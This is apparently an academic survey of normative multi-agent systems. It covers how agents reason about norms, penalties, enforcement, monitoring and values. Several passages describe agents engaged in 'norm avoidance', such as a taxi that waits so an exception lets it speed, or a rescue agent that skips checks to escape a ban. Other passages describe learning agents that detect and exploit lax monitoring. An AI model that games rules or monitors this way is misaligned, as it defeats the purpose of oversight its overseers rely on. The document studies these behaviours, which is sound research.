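In a flood example, the agent's plan for a high-risk area X is to isolate X, evacuate everyone to area Y, and send emergency services to X from area Z. The areas are numbered. Y and Z must be low-risk, and Y must have the lower number. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another requires that emergency services come from nearby. Isolating an area makes the next-numbered area unsafe.

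Suppose area 2 floods, areas 1, 3 and 4 are low-risk, and "nearby" means next to area 2. The agent can fill in the plan in three ways:

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Complies with both norms |
| 1 | 4 | Violates the obligation, since area 4 is not nearby |
| 3 | 4 | Violates both, since isolating area 2 has made area 3 unsafe |

The ν-BDI agent keeps the evacuation plan and chooses the first version, whereas an agent that discarded any plan capable of violating a norm would have no evacuation plan left. If area 1 were also high-risk, only the third version would remain, and the agent could then violate the norms rather than abandon the evacuation. Meneguzzi and colleagues let the agent violate norms selectively and incrementally when it cannot otherwise achieve a goal, using utility to choose.

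The method depends on predicting the effects of each action, such as how isolating area 2 affects area 3. Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that actions always succeed, because existing BDI systems did not model how actions might fail. Within that limit the method is practical. Their complexity analysis and tests in a running agent showed that checking the norms added little computation to the agent's reasoning.

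### From a recognised norm to a normative goal

The agents above are given their norms. Andrighetto and colleagues designed the EMIL-A architecture (from "EMergence in the Loop") for societies in which norms emerge and spread, so its agents first have to notice them. An agent may come to believe, from what happens around it, that a certain norm exists and applies to it. This normative belief may lead to a normative goal, to do what the norm requires, which can then become an intention with a plan to carry it out.

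A car that has seen many others stop for traffic from the left might in this way come to believe that stopping is required, and adopt stopping as a goal. That goal then competes on equal terms with its other goals, such as arriving by nine. The agent stores the norms it has recognised in long-term memory, along with a repertoire of actions that comply with them. It chooses based on how salient a norm is and the expected utility of complying, including possible sanctions and incentives. Alcaraz points out that the model does not represent sanctions explicitly or specify how agents plan normative actions. The missing account of planning matters for any agent that must fit several goals and norms into one course of action.

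### Plans that pay for their violations

Shams, De Vos and colleagues address that problem in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*. Their agent has no plan library. It generates every sequence of actions that achieves at least one of its goals, including sequences that break norms, and gives each plan π a utility:

Utility(π) = the sum of v(g) over the goals g that π achieves − the sum of c(n) over the norms n that π violates

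Here v(g) is the value of a goal and c(n) is the cost of violating a norm. The agent picks a plan with the highest utility. If a plan triggers the same norm twice and violates it both times, the cost is counted twice.

In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp 18. The agent must not start building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, and each violation costs 5. A second norm, about poisoned water, does not affect the result. Shams and colleagues compare three plans:

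| Plan | Value of goals | Cost of violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Hospital and camp, building too soon after two shocks | 43 | 10 | 33 |
| Hospital and camp, with no violation | 43 | 0 | 43 |

The best plan breaks no norm. But suppose the rescuers must keep checking for shocks until they build, and they detect two. The third plan is then unavailable, and the agent chooses the second because the camp adds 18 and the two violations subtract 10. The agent makes this choice as long as each violation subtracts less than 9. If each subtracts more than 9, the agent runs the hospital and leaves the survivors without a camp.

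The example also contains a loophole. In this model, a norm's condition is one of the agent's own actions, so the ban on building begins only when the agent detects a shock. An agent that does not check for shocks shortly before building avoids the ban and incurs no penalty, although the norm is meant to keep people from building on shaking ground.

An agent that evaluates whole plans, rather than deciding norm by norm, can accept a small violation now to avoid a larger one later. It can also fit two seemingly incompatible goals into one plan by pursuing them at different times. Panagiotidi and colleagues' planner instead checks the agent's normative position after every action, which is slow and gives the utility of only one step at a time. Shams and colleagues wrote their planner in a logic programming language and proved that it finds exactly the plans their definitions allow. They present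 it as a proof of concept for a single agent, and it does not yet replan when something interrupts a plan.

### Fewest violations first

Alcaraz's thesis keeps goals and norms on separate scales. It proposes a pipeline named after Pinocchio, in which a reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A separate program, the judge, acts as its conscience and signals after each action whether the agent has violated a norm.

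The judge has to handle exceptions to norms, which people disagree about. Alcaraz represents each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, by a set of arguments and a record of which arguments defeat which. For example, a taxi might stop on a city road where a norm forbids stopping. The company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi defeats the norm, but the police's argument that there is a parking space nearby defeats the company's argument. Nothing defeats the police's argument, so the norm applies and the judge reports a violation.

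During training the agent learns two estimates for each action, the reward it can expect and the number of violations. It then chooses in two steps. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and among these it takes the one with the highest expected reward. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi in a 50 km/h zone has a customer waiting at the roadside:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
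|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent drives at 50 km/h. An agent that subtracted a penalty for each violation, as in the earthquake example, would stop on the road whenever that penalty was below 40.

Alcaraz tested the agent in a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, it earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating any norm. It lost the other two because it could not tell exactly when the time of day was about to change, which affected one of the exceptions. In another version, the simulation randomly cancelled the exception to the speed limit, to imitate a human operator stepping in, and the agent learned to obey the limit when this happened.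 These results show that the two-step choice works in a small world with three norms, but not how well it would work on real roads, where the agent would first have to recognise things such as parking spaces.

Writing the arguments by hand is laborious, so the pipeline includes an algorithm, ARIA, that learns them from data. Across six standard datasets on subjects such as voting records, medical diagnosis and wine, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy, about two points above a common statistical classifier. That lead came entirely from one dataset on heart disease, and on the other five ARIA averaged about two points below the classifier. None of the six concerns norms, so the test measures how well ARIA classifies more than how well it recovers exceptions. A seventh dataset, closer to the subject of norms, recorded people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA predicted 98.4%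 of its test cases with a small set of arguments about matters such as who was crossing legally. Alcaraz evaluated each part of the pipeline separately, and the taxi's arguments were written by hand.

### Exceptions that an agent brings about

In one version of the taxi test, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. The norm against speeding had an exception for a taxi that was running late in the evening. The agent learned to wait for evening before collecting its passenger, so that it could then drive fast. It violated no norm and earned the highest possible reward. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which an agent complies with the wording of a norm but defeats its purpose, often by bringing about an exception itself. Skipping the check for shocks in the earthquake example is similar, though there the agent prevents the norm from applying at all.

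An agent that uses an exception is not always at fault, as when a car has to drive on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road. Alcaraz therefore asks whether the agent caused the exception, whether it had another legitimate goal in doing so, and whether it could have reached its goal while complying fully. These questions give six test cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds.

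An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case out of six. Adding a rule against exploiting exceptions that the agent itself had caused raised this to four, and giving priority to fully compliant routes raised it to five. The most elaborate method also excused an agent that had caused the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, and it behaved correctly in all six. The last two methods differed on a case in which a household takes less energy than it needs from a shared pool so that its neighbours can have more, which qualifies it to buy from the national grid. Alcaraz thinks the purchase is acceptable but accepts that others may disagree. The score of six out of six therefore measures agreement with Alcaraz's own definition, in small environments built to illustrate it. The two highest-scoring methods also need the designer to mark which states count as achieving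 a goal.

### Whether a violation should have a price

Alcaraz's main argument against subtracting a penalty for each violation is that the agent may still find it worthwhile to break the norm. If there is no limit on the reward, no fixed penalty can prevent this. A duty is supposed to hold whether or not breaking it would benefit the agent, but a penalty makes the norm one more thing to weigh against its goals. The problem gets worse when a system changes. If someone later gives the earthquake agent a third goal worth 1,000, penalties of 5 and 10 that once deterred it become negligible, even though the norms have not changed.

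Setting the reward to zero for any action that violates a norm is no better. An action with a negative reward would rise to zero if it also broke a norm, and breaking two norms would be penalised no more than breaking one.

Shams and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that an agent is sometimes better off violating a norm, either to achieve an important goal or to comply with a more important norm. The earthquake example supports them if the rescuers have to keep checking for shocks, because every plan for the camp then involves a violation. An agent that put minimizing violations first would choose the hospital alone, even if the camp were worth 18,000. Such strict priority would also make the agent choose an action with a slightly lower risk of a minor violation over another action, however much better the other was for its goals.

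Alcaraz accepts that strict priority can be too rigid, and offers a version with a margin of tolerance. If three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20, an agent with a margin of 0.3 considers only the first two and takes the second. It will not take the third however large the reward, whereas an agent that traded violations against reward would take it if the reward were large enough. But the margin applies to each decision separately, so small violations can accumulate. On a map with a short cut across the pavement, an agent with a margin of one violation took the short cut, while the strict agent did not.

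Giving norms strict priority over rewards does not remove the need for numbers. When every available action violates some norm, an agent that only counts violations treats a minor parking offence and dangerous speeding as equally bad. Alcaraz suggests weighting the norms or ranking them. The weights again set trade-offs, but only between norms, so no reward can outweigh a norm.

Another answer is to write the justified cases into the norm as exceptions, so that an agent using one in an emergency does not violate the norm. The designer then has to foresee the emergencies instead of assigning them values for the agent to weigh. An agent can also use a poorly planned exception in ways the designer did not intend, as the taxi that waited for evening did. The ν-BDI agent takes a middle course by considering violation only when it cannot otherwise reach a goal. This rules out breaking a norm for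 convenience but does not settle which goals justify a violation.

Subtracting a numerical penalty for a violation from the value of a goal is easiest to defend where compensation can make good the harm, as with a late delivery, and where the designer can trust the values of all the goals. Where a violation could injure someone, a ranking or a narrow margin is safer, because an error in a goal's value cannot then justify the violation. A penalty that reflects the value the norm protects gives the agent a reason to comply even when nobody is watching. If the penalty represents only the expected fine, it shrinks with the chance of being caught and falls to zero for an agent certain of escaping detection.

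## Monitors, sanctions and barriers: enforcing norms, from 2001

Designers can make violations impossible, so that compliance does not depend on the chance of being caught. Around 2001, researchers studying electronic trade designed whole systems this way.

### Institutions that block forbidden moves

Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) compare open systems with human societies, which use institutions to set the rules for particular kinds of interaction. An electronic institution does the same for software agents. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2001) worked on describing such institutions formally in *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions*. *Formalizing a Language for Institutions and Norms*, also from 2001, argues that electronic institutions could give electronic traders some of the trust that a physical market gains from its premises and presence.

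An electronic institution divides its business into scenes, such as an auction or the settling of accounts. Agents play roles in each scene, and norms determine what each role may do. Agents can act only by sending messages, and the institution's software checks each message before passing it on. If a buyer bids after the auctioneer has closed the lot, the software discards the bid.

This is regimentation, and it suits prohibitions better than obligations. A filter cannot make a buyer pay. The software can take the money from a deposit, or refuse the buyer's other messages until the buyer pays, but it can act only on things it controls, so it cannot make a seller pack the right goods.

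Regimentation also prevents violations that the designer might have welcomed. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) contrast closing a road with fining the cars that enter it. A closed road would also stop an ambulance, whereas a fine would let its driver decide that the trip is worth the money.

### When a fine is enough

Suppose that breaking a norm unnoticed leaves an agent better off by an amount g than complying would. The system detects a violation with probability p, and detection costs the agent s. By violating the norm, the agent gains g − p × s on average, so a self-interested agent complies when

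g < p × s

*Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) models agents of this kind, which break a norm when they expect more reward from doing so than from complying. A sanction can also be a reward. If the system detects compliance with the same probability and rewards it with r, the condition becomes g < p × (s + r).

For example, suppose the delivery car can save time worth 8 euros by crossing the junction out of turn:

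| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected loss | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 euros | 5 euros | Crosses |
| 20% | 50 euros | 10 euros | Waits |
| 10% | 100 euros | 10 euros | Waits |
| 10% | 100 euros, but the car has only 60 | 6 euros | Crosses |

Doubling the fine deters the car as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it is cheaper because it needs no extra cameras. But a fine cannot take more than the agent has, as the last row shows. In an open system, the agent may also leave without paying and return under another name.

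A barrier is the limiting case of the inequality, in which detection is certain (p = 1) and the agent loses whatever it would have gained (s ≥ g). A designer therefore doesn't need to know g to build a barrier, but has to estimate it to set a fine, because a fine that deters most cars will not deter one with an unusually valuable delivery.

### What monitoring costs

*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) adds norms to the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The standard model lists the states an agent can be in, its actions, the probability of each result and the reward in each state. The normative version adds penalties for certain states, limits on which states the agent can enter, and the probability that the enforcer detects a violation. Fagundes and colleagues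 simulated norm-compliant and self-interested agents under different penalties and chances of detection to measure how much an agent loses by complying.

Monitoring also uses the enforcer's resources. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated agents that travel along lanes of cells between randomly chosen gateways. Each agent knows its own position but not the others', so a norm for each of the eight lanes sets the direction of travel. When the enforcer detects an agent going the wrong way, it fines the agent and turns it round. This sanction is partly a barrier because it stops the violation from continuing. The agents know the overall probability of detection but not whether the enforcer will detect a particular violation.

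The enforcer keeps the fines. It pays 0.05 reward units per sanction, plus a monitoring cost that rises exponentially with the detection probability and the number of agents. In runs of a million time steps with ten agents, Fagundes and colleagues varied the detection probability from 1% to 13%. The enforcer profited at probabilities up to about 9%, and profited most at 3%.

They warn that detection as low as 3% may let through so many violations that the norms no longer coordinate the traffic. An enforcer funded by fines depends on violations for its income, so its most profitable level of monitoring can be bad for the system. The percentages apply only to this simulation. Its cost functions are illustrative, and the paper gives the fine as 0.1 reward units in one place and 1 unit in another.

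Much work on monitoring assumes that it requires no resources or that resources are unlimited. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado (2018) criticises these assumptions and presents a monitor that selects which resources to deploy and checks compliance with incomplete information. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi study where to place monitors on a limited budget when each can observe only part of the system.

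A designer can also change the norm to suit the monitor. *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors* (2014) shows how to replace an ideal norm with one that the available monitor can check perfectly, and that detects at least as many violations of the ideal norm as any other such replacement. Suppose a road has a limit of 50 km/h but cameras only at two points a kilometre apart. The cameras cannot check the limit itself, but they can check a norm that forbids covering the kilometre in less than 72 seconds. Anyone who breaks the second norm must have exceeded 50 km/h at some point, but a driver who speeds and then slows down enough will not be detected.

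### Agents that misjudge the monitor

The compliance inequality uses the true probability of detection, but an agent acts on its own estimate of that probability. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, examined what happens when the two differ. They call the true probability the enforcement intensity.

In an example by Meneguzzi and colleagues, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid, and a norm forbids stopping in the middle cell. Stopping there earns 0.5 if unnoticed and loses 1 if detected. With enforcement intensity p, stopping earns 0.5 × (1 − p) − p on average, which is positive only if p is below a third. Eleven agents each learned the best behaviour for a different intensity, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers then put all eleven agents in a world with an intensity of 0.5.

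Agents that had assumed too low an intensity earned less from the middle cell than they expected, and the extra sanctions gave them a reason to change. Those that had assumed too high an intensity had no such reason, because an agent that never parks does not find out that checks are rarer than it assumed. Meneguzzi and colleagues write that these agents could have earned more by parking. With the rewards they give, this is true only at intensities below a third. At 0.5, for example, parking loses 0.25 on average.

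The enforcer can still exploit the effect. Suppose it monitors a newcomer at an intensity of 0.5 until the agent has learned to comply, then cuts the intensity to 0.2. Parking would now earn 0.2 on average, but the agent keeps complying, and the enforcer saves money. Meneguzzi and colleagues propose this strategy for agents whose behaviour is fixed or changes slowly. It would probably fail if agents kept experimenting or told one another what they had got away with.

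*Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that start with no knowledge of how their actions turn out or how likely detection is, and learn both by trial and error. The agents found violations more rewarding when enforcement was lax and less attractive as it increased, which shows that learning agents can discover and exploit lax monitoring.

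An enforcer that learns how strictly to monitor faces a different difficulty, because its records contain only what its monitoring has caught. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study this problem with an economic model in which the conditions for monitoring change unseen. The enforcer uses data on past infractions to decide when and how intensively to monitor, and each decision affects what data it collects next. They found that the past data are useless to an enforcer that considers only the immediate benefit of monitoring. To benefit from the data, an enforcer sometimes has to monitor in order to learn.

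Even a perfect monitor detects only violations. It would have reported nothing about Alcaraz's taxi, which waited until evening so that an exception would allow it to speed.

### Who does the enforcing

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* distinguishes enforcement by a single authority, by some of the agents, and by each agent on itself. A single authority is the simplest to design, but it becomes impractical in a large, widely distributed system, where one monitor would have to follow every interaction.

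When agents enforce norms on one another, their duty to do so can itself be a norm. Lopez y Lopez and colleagues use two levels of norms. A primary norm might require cars to give way. If a car violates it, a secondary norm might require a police agent to fine the car. Another secondary norm could require an agent to reward compliance. The enforcers have goals of their own, so the compliance inequality applies to them too. A police agent with more important goals to pursue will not issue the fine unless neglecting its duty also carries a penalty.

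The paper adopts a model that divides sanctioning into five jobs, which one or more agents can perform. A detector notices actions that norms regulate. An evaluator decides whether an action complies and which sanction, if any, is appropriate, taking account of earlier sanctions. An executor applies the sanction, and a controller checks whether it has the intended effect. A legislator uses this record to revise the norms and sanctions. Many agent architectures do much less. The n-BDI architecture, for example, always punishes violations and rewards compliance.

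Reinforcement learning agents can be trained to enforce norms on themselves using normative restraining bolts, which penalize each violation during training. According to an article on AIhub, these can handle conditional obligations and exceptions, but the designer must tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever the norms change. A newer version treats each norm as a separate objective. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts the original method to deep neural networks, because most approaches to norm-sensitive learning agents suit only environments with a modest number of states.

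### Sanctions in programming languages

Norm programming languages let a designer write norms that a program can interpret while the agents run. They differ in how they treat the sanction:

| Language | How it represents a sanction |
|---|---|
| NoA | A separate construct, but only as shorthand for an obligation to carry out the sanction |
| NPL | An obligation on some agent |
| N-2APL | Part of the norm, as a change to the environment that follows a violation |
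| NPL(s) | A separate rule with its own condition |

NPL, the Normative Programming Language, has just two basic constructs, obligation and regimentation. To prohibit something, the designer either makes it impossible (regimentation) or obliges an agent to deal with it when it happens. NPL(s) extends this language with sanction rules. Each norm can name the rules to apply when an agent fulfils the obligation, fails to fulfil it, or no longer has it because the circumstances have changed.

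In the paper's example, a reading above 5 obliges an agent called Alice to achieve a certain state within three seconds. The reading is 20 and Alice misses the deadline, so the program consults this rule:

sanction-rule sr1(A,V) : not emergency(A) -> sanction(A, fine(V))

Alice is not in an emergency, so the rule creates a fine of 20. The fine triggers a second norm, which multiplies it by a surcharge of 10 and obliges another agent, Bob, to apply the resulting fine of 200 within two seconds. If Bob fails to do so, another rule creates a sanction that removes him from the system.

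Keeping the rule separate lets the sanction depend on circumstances that are irrelevant to the norm. Alice's emergency would excuse her from the fine, but the record would still show that she violated the obligation. A designer can also change the fine without rewriting the norm. In the example, no norm obliges anyone to remove Bob. An enforcer for Bob would also need an enforcer, so at some point the platform itself has to act.

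### Revising a fine while the system runs

The designer usually guesses the size of the fine in such a rule. In a 2019 study, Dell'Anna and colleagues had the system adjust the fine on a simulated two-lane ring road. The city's goals are to have fewer than 10% of the cars at a standstill and an average lap time below 2.5 times the theoretical time on a free road. There are 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle in the outer lane, which gives four contexts. The speed limit is 3 or 8 metres per second, and the fine is 0, 1, 2 or 3 units.

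Cautious drivers prefer to go slowly anyway. The other three types prefer to drive fast and will pay up to 0, 1 or 2 units to do so. Monitoring is perfect, so a driver complies once the fine exceeds its budget. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested three populations: an equal mix of the four types, one with 75% cautious drivers, and one with 75% fast drivers who will pay 2. The share of drivers with a reason to speed follows from these budgets:

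| Fine | Equal mix | Mostly cautious | Mostly willing to pay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fine of 3 stops all deliberate speeding, but that may not serve the city's objectives. From monitoring data, the system learns how often the objectives are met in each context when drivers obey the norm and when they violate it. It does this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. The overall chance of success is

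P(success) = P(success | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(success | violated) × P(violated)

If the probability of success is 0.4 under obedience and 0.9 under violation, a violation rate of one half gives 0.65, and a sanction that secured full compliance would lower this to 0.4. Something similar happened in the simulation with mostly cautious drivers and the 3 m/s limit. Only 10 of the 256 combinations of fines for the four contexts reached the target. All 10 required a violation rate of 9% to 17% when traffic was light and there was an obstacle, and at least some violations when there was no obstacle.

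Dell'Anna and colleagues compared two ways of revising the fine. The "synergy" method determines only whether obedience helps or hurts, then moves to the nearest untried fine that should change the violation rate in the right direction. The "sensitivity" method also estimates how large the change must be. Across six scenarios, sensitivity needed an average of 4.98 steps to find a good combination and synergy needed 14.73. Three search methods that did not use the data averaged 92.39 steps, but one very slow method, at 209, inflates that figure. The best of the three averaged 31.48, about six times as many as sensitivity. In the difficult scenario with mostly cautious drivers, synergy took 50 steps, more than the 29 taken by the best search method.

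The method requires the types of driver and their budgets as input, and an open system would have to estimate these. It also relies on perfect monitoring. If the system caught only one speeding driver in ten, the expected loss from a fine of 3 would be 0.3, and a self-interested driver willing to pay 1 would ignore it. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz returned to the subject in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020).

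Adjusting the fine also leaves the norm unchanged. If a speed limit works only when about a tenth of drivers break it, the limit is probably wrong, and a fine that maintains that violation rate makes speeding depend on what drivers can pay. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues use data from the running system to revise the prohibitions, including their conditions and deadlines.

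## Values as reasons for choosing actions, from 2005

An agent that cares about what a norm protects has a reason to comply even without monitors or fines, and it may also notice when following the norm would do harm. To build such an agent, researchers had to connect abstract values to particular actions, which they did first with arguments and later with numbers.

### Arguments that cite a value

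Walton had described practical reasoning with a simple pattern in which an agent that has a goal ought to perform an action that is sufficient to achieve it. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, objected that "goal" is ambiguous. It can mean the direct effects of the action, the state that the agent wanted those effects to bring about, or the underlying reason for wanting that state. In their scheme, which separates the three, an agent in circumstances R should perform action A to reach new circumstances S, which achieve goal G, which promotes value V.

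At the junction, for example, a car is approaching from the left (R), so the delivery car should stop (A). The other car will then pass first (S) and the two will not collide (G), which promotes safety (V). A BDI agent can get most of this from its plan library, since R is the precondition of a plan and S is the state the plan produces. The value is the new part and explains why the agent has the goal.

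Such an argument stands only until someone challenges it successfully. Atkinson and colleagues list eleven critical questions that generate the challenges:

- Three concern facts: whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action has the stated effects, and whether those effects achieve the goal.
- One asks whether the goal really promotes the value.
- Three ask whether another action would produce the same effects, achieve the same goal or promote the same value.
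- Four concern side effects. The action might demote the value it is meant to promote, demote another value, promote another value, or rule out a different action that would promote another value.

Their example is a dilemma from legal philosophy. Hal and Carla are diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal has no permission to enter. The critical questions produce these arguments:

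| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, so that he lives | Life | |
| A2 | He should not, because it belongs to Carla | Property | A1 |
| A3 | He should not, because Carla may die without it | Life | A1 |
| A4 | It is only an assumption that Carla would run out | Truth | A3 |
| A5 | Carla in fact has plenty | Truth | A3 |
| A6 | Hal should replace what he takes | Property | A2 |

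Atkinson and colleagues use Bench-Capon's 2003 value-based argumentation framework to determine which arguments an agent accepts. In this framework, an attacking argument defeats its target unless the agent ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so an attack always succeeds when both arguments cite the same value. The agent accepts the largest set of arguments that do not defeat one another and that can defeat any outside argument that defeats one of them. The actions these arguments support become the agent's intentions.

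A4 and A5 are about facts, which every agent must rank highest, so A3 fails. Without A6, Hal may take the insulin if the agent ranks life above property, but not if it ranks property above life. A6 removes this disagreement because it is based on property, as A2 is, and so defeats A2 under any ordering. Hal may then take the insulin but must replace it.

The method needs no numbers, and it separates disputes about facts from disputes about priorities. But ranking values ignores how much is at stake. An agent that ranks life above property would break into a house to remove a tiny risk to someone's life, much as a social BOID agent gives up its most important desire for its most trivial obligation. Atkinson and colleagues record how strongly a goal promotes or demotes a value, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their attacks use only whether the number is positive or negative.

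Recent work relaxes this. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), each agent has its own estimate of how far a fact promotes or violates a value, and a threshold below which it treats the fact as irrelevant. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) also demonstrates a structural limit of orderings, using four arguments, two of which attack each other. An agent can always accept at least one of those two, whatever values the four arguments are based on and however it ranks those values. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) measures how far agents that rank values differently still agree.

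### When values justify breaking a norm

An agent that reasons this way can ask which values a norm serves, and whether obeying it would serve them now. Consider the British rule of driving on the left, which promotes both safety and progress. A parked van blocks the left-hand lane, and the driver behind it has three sensible options:

| Option | Obeys the rule? | Road ahead clear | Car approaching |
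|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | Yes | Safe, but no progress | Safe, but no progress |
| Move into the right-hand lane | No | Safe, with progress | Progress if the other car gives way, otherwise a head-on collision |
| Drive along the pavement | No | Progress, but a danger to pedestrians | Progress, but a danger to pedestrians |

On a clear road, moving to the right demotes neither safety nor progress, so the agent should break the rule rather than stop, whichever value it ranks higher. It should move to the right rather than onto the pavement, because driving on the pavement would endanger people for no extra benefit. If a car is approaching, the choice depends on how the agent ranks the two values and on what it expects the other driver to do. An agent that puts safety first will wait.

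In earlier work, someone had to foresee such cases. Alcaraz's taxi could stop on the road only because the designer had supplied an argument for an exception. A value-based agent can deal with an obstruction that the rule does not mention, if it can predict how each action will affect the values. The values behind a norm can give the agent reasons to follow it in general and to violate it occasionally.

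This freedom creates a problem for other road users, who rely on the rule. If every driver decides afresh which side to use, oncoming drivers can no longer predict what they will meet. The agent will take this into account only if it values predictability or works out the effect on safety. It also needs an acceptable ordering of its values, since one that put the driver's progress above other people's safety would justify overtaking into oncoming traffic. A designer could look for acceptable orderings in court decisions, which often show a judge preferring one purpose to another, but these decisions may be consistent with several orderings.

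### A robot that chooses a meal

In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues replaced the fixed ordering with priorities that change over time. They wanted agents to behave consistently across unrelated decisions. For instance, someone trying to lose weight may eat cake on a birthday but could still walk to the shop to buy it.

Their example is a robot that orders and serves meals for an elderly user. A value tree connects the robot's main value, supporting the user, to abstract values from Schwartz's theory, and then to four concrete values: following the user's wishes ("desire"), health, wealth and sustainability. Goals such as serving a healthy meal are placed below these.

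A second tree, the goal-plan tree, holds what the robot can do. Each goal has one or more plans, of which the robot needs one, and each plan has subgoals, all of which it must achieve. Here the main plan has three subgoals: choosing a meal, preparing it and consuming it. The designer labels plans with their effects on the values, and the robot adds up the labels along each route through the tree:

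| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational chain | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

The figures for local pizza are averages because there is an even chance that the weather will be good enough to walk to the shop. Eating pizza lowers health by 5 points, but walking there restores 4.

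Each value v has a target T(v) and a current state S(v), the level at which the user experiences it. The state decays if nothing promotes the value for a while. The current importance of the value is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

where sal(v, g) is the value's salience, or relevance, to the goal g. Cranefield and colleagues use f(x) = (max{x, 0})², so a shortfall of 20 points counts four times as much as one of 10, and a surplus counts for nothing. The robot chooses the meal that will leave the smallest total importance.

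Suppose every value has a target of 100 and equal salience. The formula then gives the following totals, depending on which value the robot has neglected:

| Starting state | Toast | Frozen meal | Local pizza | Chain pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values at 100 | 101 | **49** | 409 | 150 |
| Desire at 50, others at 100 | 2,126 | 1,649 | 1,309 | **1,050** |
| Health at 50, others at 100 | 3,601 | **1,649** | 3,209 | 3,150 |
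| Wealth at 50, others at 100 | **2,701** | 3,249 | 4,909 | 3,650 |
| Sustainability at 50, others at 100 | **1,001** | 1,274 | 2,131 | 3,150 |

When every value is at its target, the robot serves the frozen meal. If it ignores the user's wishes for long enough, desire decays below about 80 and the robot orders chain pizza. The pizza raises desire again, so the next meal may be different. A fixed ordering of values cannot produce this alternation, which resembles the way people pursue competing values at different times.

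The paper's main example does not fit its formula. Cranefield and colleagues start with desire at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20, and report that the robot chooses local pizza. The formula gives the frozen meal 6,554, toast 7,641, local pizza 9,521 and chain pizza 11,150, so the robot should choose the frozen meal, which has the lowest score. Desire is already above its target, so the pizza's advantage there does not improve its score. The frozen meal is better for each of the other three values, so no set of saliences would make local pizza the better choice. The labels do fit two of the other results, in which the frozen meal wins when all values are equally important and toast wins when wealth overrides everything else.

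The programmer marks the goals that need value-based reasoning. A translator turns the part of the tree below each such goal into constraints, and a standard solver finds the best complete route. The solver considers whole routes because the choice of meal determines which later steps are possible. It solved the meal problem, which had 194 variables and 370 constraints, in about a quarter of a second. Cranefield and colleagues left larger problems to future work.

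### Agents that consider other people's values

The meal robot considers one user's values and no norms. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent without norms would need a complete understanding of values to make morally correct decisions. Their agents consider norms and everyone an action affects, but may break a norm that conflicts with another norm or with people's values.

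In their example, a phone app shares its user's location. Frank, a student, has promised his mother, Grace, that she will know where he is when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, and Harold about privacy. The app can share the location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

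The app first estimates how far each option promotes each person's values, taking account of the norms and sanctions. It then uses VIKOR, an established method for decisions with several criteria. For each value of each person, the loss under an option is

loss = weight × (best score − score under this option) / (best score − worst score)

If every option gives the same score, the loss is zero. S is the sum of an option's losses, and R is its largest single loss. The app rescales both to run from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and combines them:

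Q = k × (rescaled S) + (1 − k) × (rescaled R)

The option with the lowest Q wins if it is clearly ahead, or if it also has both the lowest S and the lowest R. With k = 0.5, the example comes out as follows:

| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
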